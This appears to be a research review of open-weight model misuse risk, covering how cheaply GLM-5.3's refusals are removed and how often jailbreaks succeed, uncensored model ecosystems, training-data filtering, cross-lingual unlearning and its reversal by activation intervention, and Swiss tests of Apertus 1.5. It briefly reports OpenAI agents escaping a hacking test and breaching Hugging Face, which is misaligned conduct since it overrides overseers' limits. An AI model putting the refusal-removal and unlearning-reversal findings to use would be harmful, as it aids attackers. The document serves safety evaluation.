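*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the US and UK institutes found in July that Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, did not gain full control of V8 with any of the 41 bugs, while the best closed models did so with an average of 20. The article suggests, based on this result, that alarm about open-weight models may be exaggerated. But the result covers only Kimi K3, and GLM-5.3 took control of V8 a few weeks later.

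### Refusals and the price of removing them

GLM-5.3 refuses when a user asks it outright to attack a critical system. Anthropic tested three ways around this refusal in a simulated world, with 50 attempts for each. Two left the model's weights unchanged, and it complied 64 percent of the time with one and 92 percent with the other. The third altered the weights, and the model complied every time.

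Fasano and colleagues correctly write that these attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. But customers can't attempt two of the three on Claude, because they require a kind of access that Anthropic doesn't sell. Only the third, which scored 64 percent on GLM-5.3, shows how well that model refuses compared with Claude.

Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of computing on specialized chips, costing roughly $4,400, to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. It estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The altered model refused 2 to 12 percent of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90 percent. This is consistent with its perfect compliance in the simulated world, because a model that refuses 5 percent of the time would still comply 50 times in a row about one time in 13.

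Other people posted uncensored versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release, so an attacker may not have to pay to uncensor it. Running the model is the larger obstacle because it needs data-center hardware, whereas most uncensored models run on a good gaming computer. But Anthropic also tested a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, which turned a known Chrome bug into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention. The computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

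The altered GLM-5.3 did as well on science questions as the original. That is a useful check, but it doesn't test hacking, which can take hundreds of steps over which small errors could accumulate. Running ExploitBench on both versions would be a better comparison.

Attackers may not need an altered version of GLM-5.3 for much of this work. Irregular tested the model as Z.ai released it on 13 simulated attacks that required several dependent steps. It refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 seems to refuse when a request is obviously criminal and to cooperate when it looks like a professional exercise, but a request for an exploit usually looks the same whether it comes from a criminal or from someone paid to test the software.

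### Anthropic's interest and Z.ai's defense

Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 is a cheap alternative that customers can run themselves. Vonk, who generally favors running models locally, points out that Anthropic's argument for keeping weights private is also an argument for depending on companies like Anthropic. The analysis ends with a request that governments test GLM-5.3's successors.

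Despite these concerns, other evaluations support the results. CAISI, which doesn't sell models, calls GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", and had earlier judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the leader when it came out. Irregular reached a similar conclusion with its own tests. Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason to question its choice of comparison than to doubt its results. GLM-5.3 looks almost level with Mythos Preview, but it is well behind Mythos 5 in Z.ai's own figures, which one might expect to be more flattering.

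Z.ai presents GLM-5.3 as a model for defenders. It trained the model in controlled environments to find security flaws and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then spent two more weeks on safety evaluation before publishing the weights. Fasano and colleagues say Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk notes that Anthropic doesn't mention the two-week wait and argues that both accounts can be true, because users could remove whatever refusals Z.ai had added.

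GLM-5.3's license contains one security condition. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, states that companies with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before they offer the model to others as a service. This condition affects only a few very large companies and does not restrict criminals who run the model on rented servers.

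Both sides agree that these models also help defenders, but they disagree about who should have them first. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their own systems, and Anthropic's program for defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

### Finding uncensored models through their relatives

GLM-5.3 is the strongest evidence of what an open-weight model could do for a criminal. To learn what criminals actually use, researchers have to study the models and services already in circulation. Lin and colleagues did this with data from July 2025, before GLM-5.3 existed.

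They could not install and test hundreds of thousands of models, and many models on Hugging Face have incomplete descriptions, so they looked at what each model was trained on and which model it was built from. A model trained on a collection of harmful answers, or built from another uncensored model, is probably uncensored even if its page doesn't say so.

They collected 17,104 models and 1,309 sets of training data, and linked each one to the models and data it was made from. They labeled some by hand, then trained a program to label the rest using their descriptions and links. The program classified 11,598 models as uncensored. On models with known labels, it was right 98.9 percent of the time, while a search for words such as "uncensored" was right 74.2 percent of the time. Counts that rely on such words, like NPR's, could therefore miss many models.

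The 98.9 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the labels also came from descriptions. The uncensored examples were models advertised or tagged as uncensored. The others came from companies and organizations that described their safety training, so the program may partly have learned to tell hobbyists from companies.

Lin and colleagues use "uncensored" both for models that lost their safeguards and for models that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral 7B, which a French company released without any moderation. Seven of the ten most downloaded models are in the form their developers released, and these seven account for about 40 percent of all the downloads. The list's total downloads are therefore a poor measure of the popularity of models that people have altered to stop refusing.

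### Scoring the harmful output

To check their classifications, Lin and colleagues sampled 48 uncensored models, added the models these were built from, and gave each one 55 harmful requests in 11 categories. They ended up with 84 uncensored models and 22 with safeguards. A program searched each answer for 227 phrases that models use when they refuse, and counted any answer without one as compliance. GPT-4o and a Llama model then rated how harmful the answers were, from 1 to 5. The table shows five of the categories, with GPT-4o's ratings.

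| Category | Compliance, with safeguards | Compliance, uncensored | Harm rating, with safeguards | Harm rating, uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 30.0% | 89.0% | 2.26 | 4.64 |
| Fraud and deception | 25.0% | 78.6% | 1.92 | 4.47 |
| Physical harm | 22.1% | 67.6% | 1.66 | 3.77 |
| Hate and violence | 19.3% | 53.3% | 1.99 | 4.47 |
| Adult content | 15.0% | 39.8% | 1.87 | 3.79 |
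| All 11 categories | 23.1% | 69.3% | 1.94 | 4.24 |

Uncensored models complied most often with requests for malicious software, and both judges gave those answers some of their highest ratings. Models with safeguards also complied relatively often with these requests, and AISI and Irregular later found the same for hacking.

The compliance rates are probably too low. If every refusal earned a rating of 1 and every other answer a 5, 69.3 percent compliance would give an average of 3.77, yet GPT-4o's average was 4.24. Either the ratings leave out refusals, or the search counted many harmful answers as refusals because they contained a phrase such as an apology or a warning. The second explanation would also help explain why the uncensored models in the table seem most reluctant to write adult content, although sexual role-play is one of their main uses.

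Nobody ran the malicious software, so a program that crashes immediately could still have earned a 5. ExploitBench is much stricter because a failed exploit earns nothing.

### From advertisements to attacks

Lin and colleagues searched seven public directories of AI tools and identified 188 web applications whose underlying models they could examine. Of these, 52 used uncensored models to offer sexual role-play, unrestricted chat, and help with hacking and malicious code. On GitHub, the team found another 229 applications built on uncensored models, mostly for uncensored chat. 10a Labs later found many more, including cybersecurity tools that attackers or defenders could use.

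Three underground forums had 32 listings related to uncensored models. The main uses were again sexual role-play, writing malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial crime chatbots and shared scripts for doing so. The listings are good evidence of criminal interest, but there are few of them, and sellers on criminal forums may not deliver what they promise.

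Some of the services are crimes in themselves. Lin and colleagues found that some of the sexual role-play involves children, and in those cases the model's output is itself the harm. Hacking output, by contrast, harms nobody until someone uses it against a victim. The study's main findings are counts of models, applications and listings, which don't show how many break-ins or frauds involved an uncensored model.

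Such a figure would be very hard to obtain. A company that hosts a model can report misuse from its own records, as Anthropic has done. If the model runs on the criminal's own machine, investigators would have to seize the machine or find traces of a particular model in the malicious code. Documented cases will therefore come disproportionately from hosted models, even if criminals mostly use uncensored ones.

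*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions that OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test in 2026 and breached Hugging Face's systems. The incident shows that models can break into defended systems outside a benchmark. It involved no criminals and no uncensored open-weight model, so it isn't evidence of how criminals use such models.

### Russian, Chinese and the language of phishing

GLM-5.3 has one score per test, with no separate results for instructions in Russian, Chinese or any other language. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's Hugging Face page for the model, lists English and Chinese as its languages, so comparing those two would be an obvious first step. Lin and colleagues also give one rating per category, and their fraud category doesn't separate phishing messages by language.

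The language of the prompt matters less for hacking than for chemistry or biology. A Russian speaker who wants an exploit could give a short instruction in Russian or machine-translated English, and the model would work mostly in code. Language could still make some difference, since the agents in the institutes' 2025 exercise had more trouble using their tools when the task was in Farsi.

The text of a phishing message has to deceive the victim. A message to customers of a Nigerian bank has to sound like the bank, in whatever mixture of English and Yoruba they would expect. A model could comply with every request for phishing messages and still write nothing that a native speaker would believe. To test whether the messages are convincing, researchers would need native speakers of each language to compare them with real ones. They would also have to translate the list of refusal phrases,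 because a search for English phrases would count a refusal in Russian as compliance.

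## Taking dangerous knowledge out of a model

Once someone has removed a model's refusals, they can use whatever the model learned in training. Some developers therefore try to limit the dangerous knowledge a model contains. They can filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. They can also use unlearning, which is further training intended to make a finished model lose particular knowledge.

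Filtering training data worked well for biology in a small experimental model, but it only slightly reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model of late 2026. Unlearning takes much less compute, but a model that has unlearned a fact in English may still produce it in Chinese, and sometimes unlearning only suppresses the fact.

### Filtering biology out of the training data

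*Deep Ignorance* describes the most thorough public test of filtering training data as a defense against tampering. In 2025, researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed mainly in how much biology the team had filtered out of the data.

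A program first searched every document for terms on a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. It flagged the documents that contained enough of these terms, about 8 percent of those in the main training data. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document. A milder version did the same for most of the training, but in the last stage it used a small classifier to read the flagged documents and keep those that merely shared some vocabulary with the dangerous ones. It removed about half as much in that stage as the strictest version did. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing that training required, even with the classifier.

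The team measured the result with 868 biology questions from WMDP, a proxy test of hazardous knowledge, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. It also wrote a harder version of the test, in which the options never appeared together and the team measured the probability the model assigned to each one separately.

On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the 868 multiple-choice questions. Filtering hardly reduced their general ability, as measured by tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology.

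### How well the filtering lasted

To simulate an attack, the team then trained the filtered models on the kind of material it had removed from their training data. The filtering remained effective through up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining withstood.

One of those other safeguards was circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But further training, even on harmless text, soon undid it, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. Many people retrain open-weight models for ordinary purposes and would not notice that they had also restored hazardous knowledge.

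The difference is probably because training a model after it has learned the material mostly hides the knowledge, so an attacker only has to uncover it, whereas a model that never learned the material has to be taught it. The team admits that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. It expects good training material to be harder to obtain than the extra steps. WMDP was expensive to develop even though its content is fairly harmless, and dangerous material would probably require more expertise. Nobody has measured how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

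Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood every attack the team tried. *Deep Ignorance* points out that a person who can find such a passage can also read it, so the model helps them less. It may still help a beginner who needs the passage explained.

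The team also tried to teach models false biology. It had another model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors, then mixed these versions into the training data. This failed, and the models' scores on the proxy test often went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

These results come from small models that can't hold a conversation or interpret images. The unfiltered model scored about 50 percent on WMDP's biology questions, far below the leading open-weight models. The study can't rule out that a much larger model could work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains in its training data.

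### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar with hacking in a model about 400 times as large. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company saw the model get steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material scattered through the general training data and to security tasks among the exercises it rewarded the model for completing successfully. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept the ordinary programming tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports the decision amid growing fears that more autonomous AI could intensify hacking.

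Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, so it could measure what they achieved. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has to take control of the program within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

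| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 points. K3.1 Pro still improved on K3 by 48 points, about five sixths of the 57 it would have gained without them.

The effect looks somewhat larger by other measures. The released model failed on 19 percent of the tasks, twice as many as the version without the cuts. Allowing three attempts per task also makes the difference look smaller. If the attempts were independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would be about 54 percent without the cuts and 43 percent with them. That could matter to an attacker who gets only one try at a live system, but it would matter very little to someone working on a copy of the software at home.

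According to Maier, Moonshot only wanted to avoid an open-weight model advancing the limits of what AI can do in hacking. The company argues that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The cuts helped with this aim. They moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it on this test, which suggests that its release gave attackers little they couldn't already download. But AISI's later tests on simulated networks showed that the cuts had not made it weak at hacking.

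### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

A fact about a particular virus may appear in only a few of the hundreds of millions of documents in a training set. If a developer removes those documents, the model has little chance of working the fact out. Much of hacking, by contrast, is ordinary programming used for a different purpose. To fix a crash, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program does with unexpected input and test the explanation. Writing an exploit for the same bug involves most of those steps. A developer that hopes to sell its model to programmers can't remove debugging skills, even if it deletes articles about exploits.

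*Deep Ignorance* notes that earlier researchers had filtered toxic text from training data without making their models consistently harder to tamper with. The team suspects that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as being rude or trying to comply with harmful requests. Hacking seems to involve both. The details of a particular security flaw are precise facts, like those in biology, while the tendency to try another approach after a failure comes from many kinds of training.

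In OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, extra training on hacking exercises barely improved the model, which also suggests that removing such material may have little effect.

Timing could explain part of Moonshot's result, however. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts came after K3 had learned about security. The biology filter applied from the start of training. The two tests were also very different, since one measured factual knowledge and the other the ability to produce working attacks. A fairer comparison would use practical tasks to test a model trained from the start without security material. It might well show a larger effect than Moonshot's 9.5 points, though the model would perhaps also be worse at writing secure code.

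### Unlearning facts about invented people

Filtering pretraining data requires training the model from scratch, whereas unlearning can start from a finished model. Researchers usually test unlearning by teaching a model about invented people, then training it to forget some of them. Because the facts about these people appear nowhere else, the researchers know exactly which language the model learned them in.

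Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, used 20 questions about each of 200 fictitious authors. They taught Qwen2.5 7B the answers in one of five languages. Then they trained it, in one language at a time, to say it didn't know the answers to the questions about two of the authors, and tested it on those questions in all five languages. They repeated the unlearning with five different samples of authors. The table shows the average scores out of 100 for questions in the language in which the model had learned the facts.

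| Language of the facts | Before unlearning | After unlearning in the same language | After unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 3 |
| German | 90 | 4 | 49 |
| Turkish | 99 | 4 | 44 |
| Russian | 95 | 5 | 85 |
| Chinese | 82 | 5 | 82 |

Unlearning almost always worked when it was done in the language in which the model had learned the facts. Unlearning in English removed about half of what the model had learned in German or Turkish, a tenth of what it had learned in Russian and none of what it had learned in Chinese. English and Chinese, the languages models see most in pretraining, generally worked better for unlearning than German, Turkish and Russian.

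Developers have to remove dangerous knowledge from a model almost one language at a time, whereas English data alone is enough to remove its refusals in nearly every language.

### Scripts and related languages

Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning carries over best between languages that share both a family and a script, as English and German do. In their results, though, script seems to matter more than family. English unlearning removed at least as much in Turkish as in German, although Turkish is unrelated to English and shares only its script. It removed far less in Russian, which belongs to the same broad family as English but uses a different script.

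The clearest evidence about scripts comes from comparing the same language in two scripts. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) used the same kind of invented facts in English, Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, plus Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters. Unlearning in English carried over better to Hindi in Latin letters than in its usual script, and the results for Chinese were similar. Since the words are the same, the script must account for the difference.

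A third study, *Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), tested the unlearning of facts and stereotypes in ten languages, using the multilingual model Aya-Expanse 8B. Similarity in sentence structure best predicted how well unlearning carried over from one language to another. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because related languages often share grammar and script, and five or ten languages are too few to separate the causes.

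Lizzo and Heck are more pessimistic about the methods themselves. They tried to remove a tenth of the facts, ten times the share that Xiang's team removed. Most methods either failed in languages other than the one used for unlearning or badly damaged the model. The exception was their own method, which finds and removes the part of the weights associated with the facts. Its effects carried over better from English to other languages than from other languages to English. Unlearning the facts in several languages together improved its results in every language they held out for testing.

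### Knowledge that is suppressed

A model may score low after unlearning because it has lost the knowledge, or only because it no longer expresses it. To find out which, Xiang and colleagues compared the models' internal activity before and after unlearning. The early and middle layers, which seem to represent meaning similarly across languages, hardly changed. Most of the change was in the later layers, which put the answer into words.

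The researchers recovered about 50 percent of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Gemma 2 by intervening in this activity, without teaching the models the facts again. They adjusted the intervention to recover as much as possible, so these are worst-case figures. Still, anyone who has downloaded the weights can alter a model's internal activity, so this kind of unlearning has the same weakness as refusal training.

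Even before any unlearning, a model can also fail to give facts in one language that it gives in another. After learning the facts in English, Qwen scored only 11 when Xiang's team asked about them in German. When the team asked in German but requested answers in English, the score rose by 61 points. Qwen could evidently process the German questions and retrieve the facts, but had trouble producing the answers in German.

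### Unlearning in eight languages at once

An obvious remedy is to unlearn the same facts in many languages at once. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, using Llama 3.1 8B and 3,800 questions about invented people. They trained the model on the answers in eight languages, including English, Bengali, Hebrew and Tamil, and then made it unlearn some of the answers in all eight.

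They wanted to know how often a fact that seemed to be gone in one language was still available in another. For any two languages, their persistence score is

persistence = facts missing in the first language but still known in the second / facts missing in the first language

If the model fails on 100 of the unlearned facts in Tamil but still answers 44 of them in Hebrew, the score is 0.44. A perfect score is zero. The table gives the averages for one common unlearning method. The last column covers Afrikaans and Spanish, in which the researchers neither taught nor unlearned the facts.

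| Share of facts unlearned | Still known in the other seven languages | Still known in Afrikaans and Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (38 facts) | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3% (114 facts) | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 5% (190 facts) | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Even after the researchers applied unlearning in eight languages, a fact missing in one language often remained in another. The problem grew considerably when they removed more than 1 percent of the facts. A developer trying to rid a model of hazardous biology would have to remove far more than 190 facts.

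Facts missing in English were the least likely to survive in other languages. When the team removed 3 percent of the facts, the score was 0.17 starting from English, meaning that on average about one in six of the facts missing in English was still available in each other language. Starting from Tamil or Hebrew, the score was 0.44. These scores alone don't show that English is the best language for checking whether unlearning has worked, because they count any wrong answer as a missing fact. A model that is worse at Tamil will appear to have forgotten facts that it could never express in Tamil. A failure in English is stronger evidence of forgetting because the model is good at English, but the fact may still be available in other languages.

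### From invented authors to hazardous knowledge

These unlearning studies used invented or ordinary facts, so their results apply to hazardous knowledge only by analogy. A model learns the invented facts in a short burst of training, often in one language, and nothing else it knows would help it guess a fictitious author's birthplace. By contrast, it learns virology from many documents in several languages, and each fact is connected to others.

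This could make real knowledge harder to unlearn, because a model can reconstruct some of it from what remains. It could also help unlearning in one language carry over to others, if models store well-known science in a form that more languages share. A direct test would take a model that learned hazardous biology in pretraining, apply unlearning in English, and then run a proxy test such as WMDP in Russian, Chinese and Yoruba.

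### Whether filters cover other languages

Filtering raises the same question at an earlier stage. A list of English keywords will miss most of a virology textbook in Russian, though it may catch some passages because scientists use Latin species names and abbreviations such as H5N1 in many languages. *Deep Ignorance* lists the mix of languages in internet text as one of the difficulties of filtering, but its tests of the models' knowledge were in English.

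If a filter missed hazardous material in Russian, an English test might not reveal the gap. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen scored 95 in Russian on facts it had learned in Russian, but only 12 on the same facts in English. A developer who filtered and tested only in English could conclude that the model lacked the hazardous knowledge, while a Russian speaker could still get answers. How serious this would be depends on how much hazardous material exists only in other languages. Scientists now publish mostly in English, so an English filter may catch most hazardous material.

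Developers have disclosed little that would settle the matter. *Deep Ignorance* notes that by August 2025 several of them, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they had removed, how much they had removed, how they had done it or how they had checked the result. Moonshot has since disclosed more about its hacking-related cuts, identifying the stages of training it changed and publishing scores with and without the cuts. But Maier notes that its announcement contains no information about the training data in general, and neither Maier nor Constantin says which languages the cuts covered.

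Some of this secrecy is justified, because a collection of everything a filter removed would be useful to an attacker. The *Deep Ignorance* team published its models and code but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. A developer could still name the languages its filter covers and publish proxy-test scores in each, without releasing any of the removed documents.

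## Swiss tests of Apertus 1.5 with its safety training removed

Developers can remove a model's refusals before publishing it and see how much dangerous help it then gives. The makers of Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open model with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, did this in five languages. OpenAI had already tested gpt-oss without its refusals before release, and government institutes had tested models with their refusals intact in ten languages. The Apertus tests combined removing refusals with testing in several languages, and covered weapons as well as other harms.

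Two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026 (ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, 2026). In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report that the uncensored versions wrote realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but that the testers found none that someone could use at home without further information.

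### The argument from absent capability

Xu and colleagues argue that developers have to judge a model's dangerous abilities separately from its refusals, because users can remove the refusals. If the uncensored version can't help someone make a weapon, the original version can't either, and how often the model refuses hardly matters.

By this argument, uneven refusals would also stop being a problem, because a model that refuses less often in Serbian than in German is no more dangerous in Serbian if it can't give useful answers in either language.

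Xu and colleagues write that the main defense against misuse is "capability limitations, rather than alignment". This argument matters more for Apertus than for most models because its developers publish the training data, code and base models as well as the finished weights. Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples in the first stage of post-training were refusals, and most of the safety training came later. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, attacks on the 8B model with its safety training intact succeeded 1.3 percent of the time with direct requests and 31.5 percent with jailbreaks written by a person.

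Testing the models only with their safety training in place could have understated their capabilities, because testers learn little about what a model knows when it mostly refuses to answer. On a set of requests that resemble harmful ones, the 8B model refused 81.5 percent and the 70B model 67.6 percent, though some of those requests deserve a refusal.

### Results by subject

The developers manually tested every version they were considering for release, in English, German, French, Italian, and Serbian written in Cyrillic. For scenarios involving a malicious user, they tested both the intact model and an uncensored version. With the intact model, the tester pretended to have a harmless interest and kept asking over several conversations.

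| Subject | Uncensored version tested? | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Yes | What someone would need at home, and what the web offers | Realistic-looking recipes, but insufficient and nothing new |
| Dual-use and military knowledge | Yes | Not stated | Nothing useful |
| Influence campaigns | Apparently | Free online detectors of AI-written text | No undetectable texts |
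| Help with sexual abuse | Yes | Other uncensored models of the same size | No more compliant |
| Hacking | Not stated | Other open-weight models | Limited usefulness, well below the others |

In the weapons tests, the uncensored models complied and gave plausible-looking recipes, but the recipes were wrong or incomplete. Xu and colleagues attribute this to "concept collapse", which apparently means that the models confuse related ideas.

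Xu and colleagues say that no recipe was sufficient "alone" for assembly at home. An incomplete recipe could still save time for someone who has other sources, so the comparison with the web matters more. In one place they say the recipes add nothing to what is available on the web, and in another they use a shallow web search as the standard. A model that adds nothing to a shallow search saves its user almost no effort, but one that only repeats what is somewhere on the web could still be a real help by gathering it into one answer. Xu and colleagues don't say in which language the testers searched, and a quick search in Serbian would probably find less than one in English.

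The weapons tests cover less than their title implies. Xu and colleagues assume a moderately sophisticated attacker who works at home and gets information by prompting the model. They don't test for help with making biological weapons, because that requires specialized equipment, or nuclear weapons, because the components are hard to obtain and assemble. They consider such tests important for the most advanced models but not a primary concern for a medium-sized one. Leaving them out is reasonable for an attacker at home, but it ignores an attacker who works in a laboratory, and it means that the manual tests provide the least information about biology.

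Some of the other standards are weak. People who read a fake journalist's biography on social media seldom run it through a detector, so a text that a detector catches may still deceive them. For hacking and sexual abuse, the developers asked whether Apertus was worse than models people can already download. A model could pass that test and still be dangerous. Because the test is about marginal risk, the warning from Bengio's team about many small increases in risk applies.

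### Criteria, cases and judges

A single risk that was both likely and severe could have blocked the release. Xu and colleagues don't publish the detailed criteria for passing, because the criteria could help malicious people. This is a good reason to withhold the weapons criteria, since a checklist for grading a recipe would tell readers what a correct recipe contains.

They also don't give the number of test cases, the number or qualifications of the people who judged the answers, or scores for each language. Publishing these details would help an attacker very little, and it would show readers whether the developers tested ten requests or a thousand, and whether a chemist or a programmer judged the answers. The developers offer a fuller review on request, so the tests may have been more thorough than the published account suggests.

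The head of safety and security used the review to advise on whether to publish. The developers found several weaknesses but considered none serious enough to stop the release.

### The outside testers

Three outside organizations also had early access to the release candidates, including the uncensored versions:

- Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's laboratory for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, received the models for an evaluation of weapons risks.
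- The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the defense ministry's procurement and technology agency, received them for an evaluation of overall risk. Xu and colleagues also credit it with testing their hacking ability.
- Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a commercial security company, tested their usefulness for hacking.

The testers were a sensible choice. Spiez Laboratory has the expertise to recognize a recipe that looks right but is wrong. The Cyber-Defence Campus studies how people can manipulate or misuse AI systems, according to its *Security Testing and Expertise* (2026). Euro Security's *Orange Cyberdefense acquires Swiss cybersecurity specialist ensec* (2025) reports that Orange Cyberdefense had about 140 professionals in Switzerland in July 2025.

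But Xu and colleagues give details only of Orange Cyberdefense's findings, in a single sentence. They don't say what Spiez Laboratory concluded, although its view of the weapons recipes would be more persuasive than the developers' own. None of the three appears to have published an account of its work on Apertus.

Outside testers can publish such work if the client agrees. Orange Cyberdefense's *E-voting 1.5.3.2 Security Audit Report* (2026), written for the Swiss Federal Chancellery, is public and covers a system at least as sensitive as a language model. A public report on Apertus could have left out the prompts and answers and still stated how many tasks the company tried, in which languages, and whether it used the uncensored version.

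### Serbian and the languages left out

Xu and colleagues chose Serbian because it is a low-resource language with a different alphabet and many speakers in Switzerland. The models refused weapons requests less often in Serbian than in the other languages, which fits the pattern in Ivanova's experiments. The developers decided this didn't affect the release, because the answers were no more useful.

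Serbian isn't a very demanding test of low-resource languages, though. It has far more text available than Tajik or Yoruba, and it is so close to Croatian and Bosnian that a model can learn much of it from them. The previous version of Apertus was about as safe in Serbian as in English on LinguaSafe's requests about crime. *Apertus* (2025) reports scores for the 70B model of 39.2 in Serbian and 39.1 in English, where lower is better.

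The smaller model may also have got worse at writing Serbian in Cyrillic. On a test of translating English news, Apertus 1.5 8B scored 8.2, down from 54.9 for its predecessor. The test compares the characters in a translation with those in a correct one, so good Serbian in Latin letters would also score very low. It is more likely that the model switched to Latin letters than that it lost its Serbian, because its score in Croatian, which uses Latin letters, hardly changed (58.0, from 57.9). If it did lose its Serbian, its useless answers in that language would be weak evidence of what it knows.

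The results in English probably matter most for the argument from absent capability, since users can often ask in English. But a model may give some facts only in the language it learned them in, as in Xiang's experiments. The developers trained Apertus 1.0 on text in 1,811 languages, about 40 percent of it not in English. Tests in these five languages could have missed technical material that the model learned only from Russian, Chinese or Arabic text.

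The argument also doesn't apply to harms caused by a model's lack of knowledge. Except in Serbian, the intact models consistently warned testers whose health questions assumed a dangerous claim was true, and they nearly always rejected a made-up lawsuit against a real person. A Serbian speaker with a medical problem is in more danger because the model has less knowledge. The developers released the models anyway, reasoning that they did better than other common open-weight models.

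### How much a failed attempt can show

No number of unhelpful answers can prove that a model is unable to help with a weapon. If a model gives useful help in 14 percent of scenarios, testers who try 20 chosen at random still have about a one in 20 chance of seeing no useful help (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a 1 percent rate with the same confidence, they would need about 300 scenarios with no useful help. Skilled testers do better because they choose the scenarios most likely to succeed, but outsiders can't make even this rough calculation for Apertus without the number of cases tested.

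A clumsy removal of refusals could also damage a model, making it look harmless. Hossain's team used an exam to rule this out, but Xu and colleagues report no such check on the uncensored versions of Apertus. Such damage may therefore explain some of the faulty recipes.

Faults in the setup can have the same effect. One company that tried the 70B model before release found that a wrong setting made it keep generating text after calling a software tool and invent the tool's result. The developers corrected the setting. There is no sign that it affected the hacking tests, but if it had, the model would have looked much worse at hacking than it was.

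The attacker in the weapons tests only prompts the model and doesn't train it further, unlike the attacker in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. People with good intentions can also train a model further, as METR had warned. EPFL researchers have built medical language models on Apertus, according to ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS. The tests covered the published models with their refusals removed, but not models that others may build from them.

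### WMDP scores

The developers also ran the WMDP benchmark, and its results are harder to reconcile with the model lacking capability. The table gives one combined score for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

| Model | WMDP |
|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 53.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 45.8% |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 54.9% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% |

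Apertus 1.5 70B scored about the same as Llama 3.3 70B, which had one of the widest safety gaps in Dombrowski's study.

The comparison may be unreliable because Qwen3.5 9B scored lower than Apertus 1.5 8B on WMDP but 15 points higher on a general exam in 15 languages. The way the developers ran WMDP may have favored some models. The hand tests also checked whether the models could write a correct procedure, which WMDP doesn't test. Still, the case for releasing Apertus depends on the unpublished hand tests, because the published scores don't show that Apertus lacks hazardous knowledge.

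### A modest model that is meant to improve

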